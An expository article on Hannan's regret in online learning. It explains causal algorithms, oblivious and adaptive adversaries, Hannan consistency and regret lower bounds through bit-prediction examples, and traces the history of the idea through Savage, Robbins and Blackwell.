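# Hannan's regret: measuring a causal online learner against the best fixed policy in hindsight

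## Deciding round by round without knowing the future

Online learning, a part of machine learning and game theory, studies repeated decisions that must each be made before their consequences are known. A commuter, for example, picks a route before finding out about the traffic. The field's main measure of success is *regret*, the learner's total loss over all rounds minus the total loss of the best single policy in hindsight. James Hannan, a mathematical statistician, introduced this measure for repeated games in 1957 and showed that a learner who randomises can push regret per round towards zero for any sequence.

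Classical statistics treats the sequence as the output of a stable random process, estimates that process from past data, and predicts from the estimate. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006), a standard textbook on the subject, drops this assumption. The sequence may come from a deterministic mechanism, a random one, or an opponent who reacts to what the learner does. With so few assumptions about the sequence, exactly what the learner may observe, and when, matters a good deal.

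### The protocol

Fix a number of rounds $T$ and a list of $N$ actions. Roth, in *Learning in Games (and Games in Learning)*, and Xu (2019), in *Intro to Online Learning*, both have each round $t$ run in this order:

1. The learner picks a probability distribution $p_t$ over the actions. (It may put all the probability on one of them.)
2. The environment picks a loss between 0 and 1 for every action, which gives a vector $\ell_t \in [0,1]^N$. It may take $p_t$ into account.
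3. A random draw from $p_t$ settles the action $I_t$, and the learner pays $\ell_t(I_t)$.
4. The learner sees the whole vector $\ell_t$, including the losses of the actions it did not take.

The order of the first three steps matters most. The learner sets its probabilities, the environment moves knowing them, and then the learner draws its action at random. The learner can therefore hide only the result of the draw from the environment.

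Step 4 is the assumption of *full information*. Under *bandit feedback*, the learner would see only the loss of the action it took, which makes the problem harder. The range from 0 to 1 is a convention. Roth points out that if losses lie between $-C_1$ and $C_2$, one can add $C_1$ to each and divide by $C_1 + C_2$, which also divides every difference between two total losses by $C_1 + C_2$.

The running example from here on is bit prediction. In each round the learner guesses the next bit $y_t$, which is 0 or 1, and incurs a loss of 1 if the guess is wrong and 0 if it is right, so total loss is the number of mistakes. The two actions are "guess 0" and "guess 1", and the loss vector is $(0,1)$ when the bit is 0 and $(1,0)$ when the bit is 1. The bits could stand for dry and wet days, or for falls and rises in a share price.

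### Causal algorithms and policies

A *causal algorithm* is a rule whose action in each round depends only on what the learner observed before that action and on the algorithm's own random draws. Formally, it is a sequence of functions $f_1, \dots, f_T$, one for each round, with

$$I_t = f_t(\ell_1, \dots, \ell_{t-1};\; U_1, \dots, U_t),$$

where $U_1, U_2, \dots$ are independent random numbers, each uniform on $[0,1]$. Past actions need no place of their own in the brackets, since they follow from the earlier losses and draws. What matters is the absence of $\ell_t$ and everything after it. There is no other restriction: the functions can be as complicated as one likes, they can change from round to round, and they can make use of $T$ if the learner knows it.

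Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi turn a random number $U_t$ into an action by dividing the unit interval into $N$ pieces of lengths $p_t(1), \dots, p_t(N)$ and playing the action whose piece contains $U_t$. Game theorists call a single action a pure strategy and a distribution over actions a mixed strategy.

The random draws must be private in a fairly strict sense. In control theory, *Minimax Regret Rates for Adaptive LQG Control on Fixed Parameter Sets* (2026) requires the controller's random variable to be independent of the noise that will later disturb the system. Without a condition like this, a random draw could contain information about the future, and the definition would not rule anything out.

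The word "causal" comes from signal processing and control, and is unrelated to causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect. An audio filter is causal if its output at each moment depends only on the sound up to that moment. A filter that averages each sample with its neighbours on both sides is non-causal, so it works on a recording but not on a live broadcast. Writers differ slightly on what counts as already known. In the control paper just mentioned, the controller reads the current measurement before it acts, while *Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking* (2026) allows the action to depend on the current state of the system but not on the current disturbance or cost. In both cases, the action cannot depend on anything revealed after it. Belmega, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2018) use the word in the same sense in *Online Convex Optimization and No-Regret Learning*,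 a tutorial for signal-processing engineers, when they contrast causal online algorithms with Hannan's benchmark, which requires perfect knowledge of the future.

In bit prediction, the rule "guess whichever bit has come up more often so far" is causal. The rule "guess whichever bit is more common in the whole sequence" guesses the same bit in every round and looks much simpler, but it isn't causal because it depends on future bits.

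A *policy* is a fixed rule that maps whatever the learner observes in a round to an action. Roth starts with the simplest policies, which ignore the observation and always play the same action. Bit prediction has two of these, "always 0" and "always 1". If the learner can read a barometer before each guess, "predict rain when the pressure is below 1,000 hectopascals" is also a policy. So is "repeat the last bit", if the learner's observation includes the previous bit. Unlike a learning algorithm, a policy does not change as losses accumulate.

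The set of policies against which one measures a learner is the *comparison class*, and $N$ is its size when it is finite. Using $N$ for both actions and policies is harmless, because of a small reduction that Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi describe. Treat policy $i$ as if it were action $i$, and charge it in each round the loss of whatever it recommends. Any finite list of policies, however elaborate, then fits the four-step protocol unchanged. (They call the members of the list "experts", a name that is still common in the literature.)

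### Why expected loss

Once the learner randomises, its actual loss depends partly on luck. The usual practice is to work with the expected loss of the round,

$$\ell_t(p_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_t(i)\,\ell_t(i),$$

which averages over the draw of $I_t$ and over nothing else. In particular, it does not average over the environment, about which nobody has assumed anything. In bit prediction, if $q_t$ is the probability of guessing 1, the expected loss is $|q_t - y_t|$. A learner who guesses 1 with probability 0.7 pays 0.3 when the bit is 1 and 0.7 when it is 0.

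One might worry that this hides bad outcomes behind a comfortable average. Over many rounds it hides very little. Given everything that has happened before round $t$, the gap $\ell_t(I_t) - \ell_t(p_t)$ averages to zero over the draw, no matter how the environment arrived at $\ell_t$, because the environment had to commit before the draw. Gaps of this kind mostly cancel. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi apply a standard inequality for such sums (the Hoeffding–Azuma inequality) and find that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

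$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(I_t) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(p_t) + \sqrt{\frac{T}{2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}.$$

For 10,000 rounds and $\delta = 0.01$, the extra term is about 152. So bad luck has at most a 1 in 100 chance of adding more than 152 mistakes, or about 1.5 per cent of the rounds, and that percentage falls as $T$ grows.

### Oblivious and adaptive adversaries

The literature often calls the environment an adversary, though Xu notes that no adversary needs to exist. The adversary is a device for worst-case analysis, since a guarantee that holds against a malicious opponent also holds for an environment with no intent, such as the weather.

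An *oblivious* adversary fixes the whole sequence $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_T$ before the first round. An *adaptive* adversary may choose each $\ell_t$ based on the learner's past actions $I_1, \dots, I_{t-1}$, so its behaviour is a sequence of functions of those actions. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give weather forecasting as a case where the oblivious model is reasonable, since a forecast does not change the weather, and the stock market as a case where it is not.

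The name "oblivious" is slightly misleading, because the oblivious adversary in Roughgarden (2014), *From Unknown Input Distributions to Instance Optimality*, knows the learner's code but not its coin flips. If the algorithm flips no coins, the adversary can run the code in advance and work out every action, so the two kinds of adversary are equally powerful. The same is nearly true for the many randomised algorithms whose distribution $p_t$ depends on past losses but not on the outcomes of past draws. An oblivious adversary can compute $p_t$ for these algorithms ahead of time, because it chose the past losses itself.

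Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi turn this observation into a lemma. If, on every fixed sequence, the expected total loss of an algorithm in that family exceeds the total loss of any single action by at most $B$, then the same bound holds against an adaptive adversary. This is because the algorithm's expected losses depend only on the loss sequence, whether the adversary fixed it in advance or chose it along the way. The lemma compares the learner with fixed actions *on the sequence that occurred*. It does not address the separate problem that an adaptive adversary might have produced a different sequence if the learner had behaved differently.

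### Why total loss cannot rank algorithms

Without assumptions about the sequence, we can't usefully judge algorithms by their total loss, even though the learner wants that loss to be small.

Xu gives the example of an environment that assigns every action a loss of 1 in every round. Every algorithm then loses exactly $T$ over $T$ rounds, the worst possible total. Xu remarks that a learner looking back on such a sequence has nothing to regret, because no other choice would have done better. The high loss is therefore not evidence of bad decisions.

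That environment cannot arise in bit prediction, where one of the two guesses is always right, but fair coin flips have the same effect. Suppose each $y_t$ is an independent fair flip. A causal algorithm bases its guess on past bits and private random draws. The new bit is independent of all of these, so the guess is wrong with probability exactly 1/2. Over $T$ rounds, every causal algorithm therefore makes $T/2$ mistakes in expectation. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2014), in *Statistical Learning and Sequential Prediction*, call such an environment an equalizer strategy because it makes the learner's moves irrelevant.

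Comparing algorithms by their worst case over all sequences, rather than in a single environment, gives a definite ranking, but it puts a learner who ignores the data at the top. Roughgarden notes that with two actions an adversary can force an expected loss of at least 1/2 in every round, even on a learner who randomises, by looking at $p_t$ and making the likelier guess wrong. No algorithm can therefore guarantee fewer than $T/2$ expected mistakes. A learner who flips a fair coin each round achieves exactly $T/2$ on every sequence, yet it still gets about 5,000 wrong on a sequence of 10,000 zeros. Rakhlin and Sridharan attribute the problem to the objective. When the goal is only a small sum of losses against an unrestricted adversary, the rounds become $T$ unrelated copies of one game, and there is "no learning to do".

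Averaging over all sequences is no better. The uniform average over the $2^T$ possible bit sequences is the fair-coin environment under another name, so every causal algorithm averages $T/2$ mistakes. The case $T = 2$ is small enough to write out in full, with expected mistakes in each cell:

| Algorithm | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Guess 0, then repeat the last bit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
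| Flip a fair coin each time | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Since the rows always have equal sums, an algorithm that beats another on one sequence must lose to it on some other sequence. Rakhlin and Sridharan credit T. Cover with a sharper result. Suppose each sequence has a target for the fraction of mistakes, and changing one bit of the sequence moves its target by at most $1/T$. Then some algorithm meets the target in expectation on every sequence if and only if the targets average at least 1/2. We can therefore ask for very few errors on the sequences we expect to see, if we accept more errors on others.

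A probability model would solve this problem by providing a baseline. If the bits were independent and each came up 1 with a known probability of 0.7, the best forecaster would always guess 1 and would be wrong 30 per cent of the time, so one could judge a learner by how far its error rate exceeded that floor. Orabona (2026), in *Online Learning*, makes the same point with a game of guessing numbers under squared loss. There the floor is $T$ times the variance of the distribution, and subtracting it corrects the score for how difficult the numbers were to guess. Without a distribution, there is no such floor. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi say that without assumptions there is no obvious baseline, and Roth says that there is no fixed optimal action to learn.

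Perfect foresight is useless as a benchmark in bit prediction. Someone who knew every bit in advance would make zero mistakes on every sequence, so subtracting that score from the learner's total loss leaves the loss unchanged. The usual remedy is to measure the learner against the best strategy in a specified comparison class on the same sequence, which Haussler and co-authors (1998) explain as a way to make the problem nontrivial.

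Whether 3,000 mistakes in predicting 10,000 bits is a good result depends on the bits. If they were all zeros, the learner did poorly. If 7,000 of them were ones, always guessing 1 would have done exactly as well. If they were fair coin flips, 3,000 is so far below the expected 5,000 mistakes that we should suspect the learner saw the bits in advance. A useful benchmark has to distinguish these cases using only the sequence. The number of mistakes made by the better constant guess does this. It is 0 in the first case, 3,000 in the second, and typically a little under 5,000 in the third.

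## What Hannan defined, and where the idea came from

For a learner who plays $I_1,\dots,I_T$ against the losses $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_T$, the modern formula for regret is

$$R_T \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(I_t)\;-\;\min_{1\le i\le N}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(i).$$

The minimum is outside the sum, so the benchmark uses one action for all $T$ rounds. Moving the minimum inside would allow a different action in each round, which is the benchmark of perfect foresight.

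Seven of the ten bits in 1101110110 are ones, so "always 1" makes 3 mistakes and "always 0" makes 7. The benchmark is the smaller number, 3. A learner who guesses 1 first and then repeats the last bit makes 5 mistakes, so its regret is 2, or 0.2 per round. If the same bits arrive in the order 1111111000, the benchmark is still 3, but this learner makes only 1 mistake and has a regret of −2. Regret can be negative because the learner, unlike the benchmark, may switch actions.

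### The Bayes envelope

Hannan's own definition looks quite different. His 1957 chapter, "Approximation to Bayes Risk in Repeated Play", is about a two-player game with a fixed table of losses, played repeatedly. Chen (1997) restated the definitions in *Applications of Play Against Past Strategies in Repetitions of a Game*, a thesis whose committee included Hannan.

Suppose the opponent has $M$ possible moves, and let $A(r,i)$ be the learner's loss when the opponent plays $r$ and the learner plays $i$. Start with a single round, in which the opponent draws a move from a distribution $x$ that the learner knows. The smallest expected loss the learner can achieve is

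$$\phi(x)=\min_{i}\sum_{r} x(r)\,A(r,i),$$

and this function $\phi$ is the *Bayes envelope*. In bit prediction, if the next bit is 1 with probability $x$, guessing 1 costs $1-x$ and guessing 0 costs $x$, so $\phi(x)=\min(x,1-x)$. On a graph, each action is a straight line and $\phi$ is the lower edge of all the lines together, hence "envelope". "Bayes" refers to the fact that a Bayesian with prior $x$ would choose the minimising action. Randomising does not help here. A mixed action's expected loss is an average of the expected losses of single actions, and an average is never below the smallest of them.

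Hannan evaluated $\phi$ at a distribution from which nobody need have drawn anything. This is the *empirical distribution* $G_T$, where $G_T(r)$ is the fraction of the $T$ rounds in which the opponent played $r$. His *modified regret*, as Gilliland and Ramamoorthi (2010), in *A Conversation with James Hannan*, define it, is the learner's average risk over the rounds minus $\phi(G_T)$. (Risk is the statistician's word for expected loss.)

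The two definitions agree. Write $r_t$ for the opponent's move in round $t$, so that $\ell_t(i)=A(r_t,i)$. Then

$$\phi(G_T)=\min_i\sum_r G_T(r)\,A(r,i)=\min_i\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}A(r_t,i)$$
$$\phantom{\phi(G_T)}=\frac1T\,\min_i\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(i).$$

The first line replaces a sum over kinds of move with a sum over rounds, and the second rewrites the terms as losses. The envelope at the empirical distribution is therefore the average loss of the best fixed action, and modified regret is $R_T/T$. If the learner randomises, its expected loss replaces its realised loss. Chen applies $\phi$ to the raw counts of moves, which multiplies everything by $T$ and so gives totals instead of averages.

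For the ten bits above, the fraction of ones is 0.7 and $\phi(0.7)=0.3$. The learner with 5 mistakes has an average loss of 0.5, so its modified regret is 0.2, as before.

This calculation uses the vocabulary of priors and risk, but it doesn't assume that the opponent behaves randomly. The benchmark depends only on the counts of ones and zeros in the sequence. Ten bits with seven ones can come in 120 orders, and the envelope is 0.3 for all of them. A player who knew only the counts in advance could reach the envelope exactly by repeating the right action. Hannan called such repetitions of a single strategy "power strategies".

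Hannan's setting is narrower than the modern one because his opponent has a finite list of moves, whereas the protocol of online learning allows any vector of losses between 0 and 1. The definition still applies in the modern setting, since the calculation depends only on the average of the loss vectors. The guarantees are harder to extend, but Chen extended them to certain infinite games by treating each move there as a randomised move in a companion finite game.

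### Realised, expected and pseudo-regret

For a learner who randomises, "regret" can mean more than one number. The formula for $R_T$, with the actions that the learner happened to draw, gives the *realised regret*. Its average over all the randomness, including any in the environment's response, is the *expected regret* $\mathbb{E}[R_T]$. There is also the *pseudo-regret*,

$$\max_{i}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(I_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(i)\right],$$

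which compares the learner with the action that is best on average, and not with whichever action turned out best on the sequence that occurred. Pseudo-regret is never larger than expected regret, because choosing the best action after seeing the sequence can only lower the benchmark.

Pseudo-regret and expected regret are equal against an oblivious adversary, because the losses are fixed and so the benchmark is not random, but they can differ greatly against an adaptive one. Suppose the first of ten bits is 0, and the adversary then sets the other nine to the learner's first guess. A learner who flips a fair coin in every round expects 5 mistakes. "Always 0" expects 4.5 mistakes and "always 1" expects 5.5, so the pseudo-regret is 0.5. But only two sequences can occur, 0000000000 and 0111111111. The better constant guess makes 0 mistakes on the first and 1 on the second, or 0.5 on average,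 so the expected regret is 4.5. Over 10,000 rounds the pseudo-regret would still be 0.5, while the expected regret would be 4,999.5.

A bound on pseudo-regret alone is therefore weak evidence about a learner in an environment that reacts to it. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's lemma on adaptive adversaries avoids this problem because it bounds the gap to every fixed action on the sequence that occurred, including the action that was best on that sequence.

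### Hannan consistency

An algorithm is *Hannan consistent* if, for every environment,

$$\Pr\left(\limsup_{T\to\infty}\;\frac{R_T}{T}\;\le\;0\right)=1.$$

Whatever the environment does, the learner's long-run average loss is, with probability one, no greater than that of the best fixed action. Hart and Mas-Colell (1999), in *A General Class of Adaptive Strategies*, define this property for a player in a game, using payoffs instead of losses. Their regret for an action is how much the player's average payoff would have changed if the player had always chosen that action and the other players' realised moves had stayed the same.

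Hannan consistency requires a single algorithm, chosen before anyone knows the sequence, that works on every sequence. *No-Regret with Bounded Computational Capacity* (Lehrer and Solan, 2003) puts the quantifiers in that order, first one strategy and then every sequence of states of nature and every action. With the order reversed, the statement would be trivial, because for any given sequence there is a causal algorithm that makes no mistakes on it, namely the one with that sequence written into its code.

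"With probability one" must also come after "for every environment", because no learner can succeed on every sequence once its random draws are fixed. The learner is then deterministic, and some sequence of bits makes it wrong every time. *Conditional Universal Consistency*, by Fudenberg and Levine, notes that every rule with this consistency property must therefore randomise in at least some situations.

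Hannan consistency allows total regret to grow large. If regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, it is 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, but per round it falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The definition sets no rate, so an algorithm could satisfy it and still be too slow to be useful. Hannan's own result, for a randomised strategy, is stronger in this respect. Gilliland's 1966 thesis, *Approximation to Bayes Risk in Sequences of Non-Finite Decision Problems*, puts the absolute modified regret at order $T^{-1/2}$, uniformly over the opponent's sequences. However, the bounds that Chen restates concern expected loss. The almost-sure form, now named after Hannan, is closer to what David Blackwell proved at the same time. Over many rounds the difference between the two forms is modest.

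Orabona calls a learner "no-regret" if, for each fixed comparator, its average regret per round tends to zero or below as $T$ grows. This is equivalent to requiring the same against the best action in hindsight when there are finitely many actions, but the two requirements can differ when there are infinitely many, because the best comparator may keep changing as $T$ grows.

### Treating a policy as an action

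The reduction of policies to actions lets the benchmark include policies that use what the learner observes before acting. If $o_t$ is the observation in round $t$ and $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N$ are the policies in the comparison class, the loss of policy $i$ is

$$\ell'_t(i)=\ell_t\big(\pi_i(o_t)\big).$$

The learner then draws a policy instead of an action. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi point out that their bounds carry over because their algorithms assume nothing about the structure of the losses. After each round, the learner must be able to work out what every policy would have lost, which it can do under full information.

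Suppose the ten bits are wet and dry days, and the learner reads a barometer each morning. The pressure was low on seven days, six of them wet, and high on three days, one of them wet. There are four policies:

| Policy | Mistakes in ten days |
|---|---|
| Always predict dry | 7 |
| Always predict rain | 3 |
| Predict rain when the pressure is low | 2 |
| Predict rain when the pressure is high | 8 |

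A learner that makes 5 mistakes has a regret of 2 against the two constant guesses but 3 against all four policies, even though its predictions are the same. A regret figure therefore means little without its comparison class.

The observation can also be the opponent's recent moves. Chen traces this idea to Johns, who introduced "extended" envelopes for compound decision problems. If policies may use the previous bit, the comparison class includes "repeat the last bit", and the order of the bits matters. With the bit before the first counted as a 1, repeating the last bit makes 1 mistake on 1111111000, while the better constant guess makes 3. On 1101110110, which has the same bits in a different order, no rule based on the previous bit makes fewer than 3.

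The reduction also helps with a small disagreement in the literature over the condition for Hannan consistency, which Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi write with "$=0$" and Hart and Mas-Colell with "$\le 0$". Consider an algorithm that is Hannan consistent over three policies: always 0, always 1, and the opposite of the last bit. On the sequence 010101…, the third policy makes at most one mistake, so the algorithm's mistakes per round tend to zero. Each constant guess is wrong half the time, so the algorithm's regret per round against the constant guesses alone tends to −1/2. The inequality is the better definition because "$=0$" would count this as a failure. For Hannan's own strategy the difference hardly matters, since its modified regret tends to zero.

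### Regret for a single decision

The idea of measuring a result by how far it falls short of the best achievable one is older than repeated games. Orabona traces it to statistician Leonard Savage's 1951 review of a book by Abraham Wald, who had based statistical decisions on two-player zero-sum games. For each possible state of the world, Savage considered how much less utility an action gives than the best action for that state. He proposed choosing the action for which the largest such difference is smallest.

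Subtracting the best result in each state can change a decision. Suppose a farmer can harvest today or wait. If it hails, the farmer loses 9 by harvesting today and 10 by waiting. If the sky stays clear, the farmer loses 6 by harvesting today and nothing by waiting. A farmer who minimises the largest possible loss harvests today, because 9 is less than 10. But if it hails, a loss of 9 is unavoidable. After the subtraction, harvesting today has a regret of 0 if it hails and 6 if it stays clear, while waiting has a regret of 1 if it hails and 0 if it stays clear. A farmer who minimises the largest regret therefore waits.

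Savage called the quantity "loss" and disliked the word "regret", which he thought was "charged with emotion". The name "regret" seems to have come from John Milnor, also in 1951. Savage attributed "little or no originality" to the idea. Wald had worked directly with utilities and assumed that the best action in every state has utility zero, which makes the two approaches mathematically equivalent. However, Orabona reports that Savage thought Wald regarded them as different.

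Chen's notation makes the step from Savage to Hannan easy to see. For a single game, the regret of a strategy at $x$ is its expected loss minus $\phi(x)$. For a repeated game, the empirical distribution of the opponent's moves replaces $x$, and the unknown "state" is the whole record of those moves, reduced to counts.

### From a set of problems to a sequence

The other source of Hannan's work was his teacher at the University of North Carolina, Herbert Robbins, who introduced the *compound decision problem* in 1951. In this problem, a statistician has $n$ measurements, each with a mean of either +1 or −1 and normally distributed noise with variance 1, and must decide the sign of every mean. Since the measurements are independent, the others seem irrelevant to any one decision.

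Robbins showed that they are not. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the means are +1, and the statistician applies one rule to every measurement separately. The best rule of this kind declares "+1" when the measurement exceeds $\tfrac12\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which is about −0.42 for $p=0.7$. The statistician does not know $p$, but the average of all $n$ measurements is close to $2p-1$, so it gives a good estimate of $p$ and hence of the threshold. *Asymptotic Solutions of the Compound Decision Problem for Two Completely Specified Distributions*, which Hannan and Robbins published in 1955, describes the resulting risk as uniformly close to the envelope of such "simple" rules once $n$ is large enough. This result already has the main parts of regret: an arbitrary arrangement of states, a benchmark that uses one rule throughout, and a procedure that nearly matches the benchmark without knowing $p$.

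Robbins's statistician sees all the data before making any decision. Hannan wanted to make the decisions one at a time. He told Gilliland and Ramamoorthi that he raised this sequential version with Robbins in his second year at Chapel Hill. Robbins replied that it was harder, because only an initial part of the data would be available at each stage. Hannan's interest in pooling information began earlier. At the University of Michigan in 1947, the lecturer C. C. Craig used to rattle the coins in his pocket and challenge the class to estimate something about that day's coins. Before that, as an army meteorologist in China, Hannan had forecast the weather by searching the records for similar days and predicting whatever had followed them.

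Hannan's 1953 thesis still dealt with sets of problems. His work on sequences began after he moved to Michigan State University that year, with a mathematical question that Blackwell had sent to Jerry Gaddum, a geometer there. Hannan helped with a proof and then generalised it so far that Gaddum dropped out. The 1957 chapter also moved from statistical problems to games. Its learner sees the opponent's past moves exactly, so the only difficulty is not knowing the future ones. In a 1956 abstract, Hannan described an extension to repeated statistical problems, in which estimates replace the observed past.

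### Priority, neglect and a name

Blackwell reached the same guarantee through his theory of approachability for games with vector payoffs, and his paper appeared in 1956. Hannan's chapter came out the next year in *Contributions to the Theory of Games, Volume III*, edited by Dresher, Tucker and Wolfe. The publication dates do not settle who was first. Hannan recalled half a century later that he told Blackwell when he had finished, that Blackwell suggested the Princeton series, and that Blackwell saw only later that approachability gave the result too. Hannan had also heard that Blackwell acknowledged Hannan's priority at a meeting, but he could not remember who had told him. *Conditional Universal Consistency* credits both men as the first to design such learning rules, which seems the safest reading.

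For more than thirty years, few people outside Hannan's circle knew the details of his work. His students continued it at Michigan State, where Gilliland extended the results to opponents with countably many moves. Researchers elsewhere rediscovered the idea. Computer scientists developed prediction with expert advice in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Feder, Merhav and Gutman published a method for forecasting binary sequences in 1992, and Foster and Vohra published a rule for choosing between two forecasters in 1993. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi identify the strategies in both papers as unrecognised cases of Hannan's. Chen proved this for Foster and Vohra's rule, derived a slightly stronger version of their theorem from Hannan's bounds, and extended the theorem from two forecasters to any finite number.

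Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, both colleagues of Hannan's, attribute the neglect partly to his cryptic style and notation. Lehrer and Solan, who were not his colleagues, also describe his proof as rather complicated and find it easier to use Blackwell's theorem. Differences in vocabulary probably contributed too. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi describe several fields that discovered the same principles independently and each developed its own terms. A computer scientist looking for "the best expert" had little reason to read a chapter on Bayes risk.

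Hannan's work gained recognition in the 1990s. The term "Hannan consistency" dates from at least March 1999, when Hart and Mas-Colell used it in the abstract of a working paper, though Gilliland and Ramamoorthi suggest that it may have first appeared in a 2001 journal article by the same pair. Fudenberg and Levine called the same property "universal consistency". Hannan retired in 2002. In 2006 the New York Times cited his work as an example of a discovery that others had made again, but misspelled his name as "James Hanna".

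## Why the benchmark needs the future and cannot be matched exactly

Hannan's benchmark depends on the future only in the choice of the best policy. The policies "always 0" and "always 1" are causal, so anyone could run either from the first round without knowing any future bits. The same is true of the barometer policies and of the experts of Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, who announce their predictions before the outcome. But nobody can causally pick the best policy, because the choice depends on total losses over all $T$ rounds. Someone watching the bits 1101110110 arrive cannot be sure until the sixth bit that "always 1" will do at least as well as "always 0". In a more even sequence, the question can stay open until the last bit.

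The foreknowledge required is small. A learner told in advance which of the two constant guesses would do better could match the benchmark exactly, and that tip is one bit. With $N$ policies the tip is about $\log_2 N$ bits, so 10 bits are enough for 1,024 policies, however long the sequence. By comparison, perfect foresight of a binary sequence of length $T$ takes $T$ bits.

Data compression has the same structure. *Sequential Prediction of Individual Sequences Under General Loss Functions* (Haussler, 1998) counts the bits an encoder uses when it adapts to a sequence as it goes, and subtracts the bits it would have used with the best constant prediction for that sequence. An encoder could find that constant by reading the whole sequence first.

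Without knowing the future losses, a learner cannot guarantee that it will match the benchmark, even for one round. Roughgarden gives an example with $T=1$ and two actions, where the loss vector is whichever of $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ is worse for the learner. The learner's expected loss is then at least 1/2, while one of the actions has zero loss. Over many rounds, the important question is how fast this shortfall grows.

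### Learners who do not randomise

A deterministic learner's worst-case regret grows linearly with $T$. If each bit is the opposite of the learner's guess, the learner is wrong in all $T$ rounds. In each round, exactly one of the two constant guesses is wrong, so their mistakes add up to $T$ and the better one makes at most $T/2$. The learner's regret is therefore at least $T/2$. For example, the rule "guess 0, then repeat the last bit" is wrong every time on 101010…, so after 100 rounds it has made 100 mistakes, while either constant guess has made 50.

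Blum and Mansour, in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, prove the version for $N$ actions. In each round, the action the learner is about to take gets a loss of 1 and the others get 0. The learner loses $T$ in total. The losses of the $N$ actions also sum to $T$, so at least one action loses at most $T/N$. With ten actions and 100 rounds, the learner loses 100 and the best action loses at most 10.

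This is why a Hannan consistent learner has to randomise. A learner that computes a probability of 0.7 by a fixed formula and then draws its guess at random counts as randomising, and the construction fails against it.

### What fair coin flips cost every learner

Randomising does not remove regret altogether. On fair coin flips every causal learner expects $T/2$ mistakes, including each of the two constant guesses. But the benchmark is whichever constant guess did better, chosen after the flips. If $S$ of the bits are ones, "always 0" makes $S$ mistakes and "always 1" makes $T-S$, and the smaller of these is

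$$\min(S,\,T-S)=\frac T2-\left|S-\frac T2\right|.$$

The expected regret of every causal learner is therefore $\mathbb{E}\,|S-T/2|$, the average distance between the number of ones and half the number of flips. The standard deviation of $S$ is $\sqrt T/2$. For large $T$ its distribution is close to normal, and a normal variable lies on average $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ standard deviations from its mean, so

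$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]\;\approx\;\frac{\sqrt T}{2}\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\;=\;\sqrt{\frac{T}{2\pi}}.$$

| Rounds | Mistakes of any causal learner | Mistakes of the better constant guess | Expected regret | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 50 | 46.02 | 3.98 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4,960.1 | 39.9 | 0.004 |

You can check the first row by hand, since the better constant guess makes no mistakes on 00 and 11 and one mistake on each of 01 and 10. Blum and Mansour get the order $\sqrt T$ without using the normal curve. No single value of $S$ has a probability above order $1/\sqrt T$, so $S$ must spread over a range of order $\sqrt T$.

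This regret comes from selection rather than ignorance of the process, since a learner who knows that the coin is fair has it too. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a table of coin-flip losses with one row per action. Each row has an expected total of $T/2$, but the expected minimum over the rows is lower, because we pick the row after seeing the totals. Similarly, if several funds buy shares at random, the best record at the end of the year will be better than any of them could have expected.

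Selecting the best policy in hindsight gains little when one policy is clearly better. If the coin lands on 1 with probability 0.7, a learner who knows this and always guesses 1 is almost certain to be playing the best constant guess over 100 flips. The gain comes when the two guesses are close, and Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2014), in *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice*, show exactly when it arises. While "always 1" is ahead by three, for example, the next fair flip is as likely to widen the lead as to narrow it, so the expected lead stays the same. When the two guesses are tied, the next flip is certain to put one of them ahead. Each tie therefore adds one to the expected lead, and the benchmark's advantage over $T/2$ is half the lead. One hundred fair flips produce about eight ties on average, counting the start but not the finish, which gives the advantage of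 about four mistakes in the table.

If a learner's expected regret averages 3.98 over the $2^{100}$ sequences of 100 bits, it must be 3.98 or more on at least one of them, though which one depends on the learner. No causal algorithm can therefore guarantee expected regret below 3.98, even against an oblivious adversary.

### More actions

With $N$ actions, let every action's loss in every round be a separate fair coin flip. Each learner still expects to lose $T/2$, but the benchmark is now the luckiest of $N$ totals. The chance that a normal variable exceeds its mean by $x$ standard deviations falls roughly like $e^{-x^2/2}$. This reaches $1/N$ at $x=\sqrt{2\ln N}$, so the luckiest of $N$ totals should lie about that many standard deviations from the mean. Multiplying by the standard deviation gives

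$$\frac{\sqrt T}{2}\,\sqrt{2\ln N}\;=\;\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

This lower bound is asymptotic, meaning that the ratio of the expected regret to the formula tends to 1 when $T$ goes to infinity first and $N$ second. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* prints the limits in the opposite order, which cannot be right. If $T$ is fixed and $N$ grows, some action eventually has no losses, so regret levels off at $T/2$ while the formula keeps increasing.

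The convergence is also slow. For 10,000 rounds, the normal approximation gives these values:

| Actions | Expected regret on independent coin-flip losses | $\sqrt{(T\ln N)/2}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 59 |
| 10 | 77 | 107 |
| 100 | 125 | 152 |
| 1,000 | 162 | 186 |

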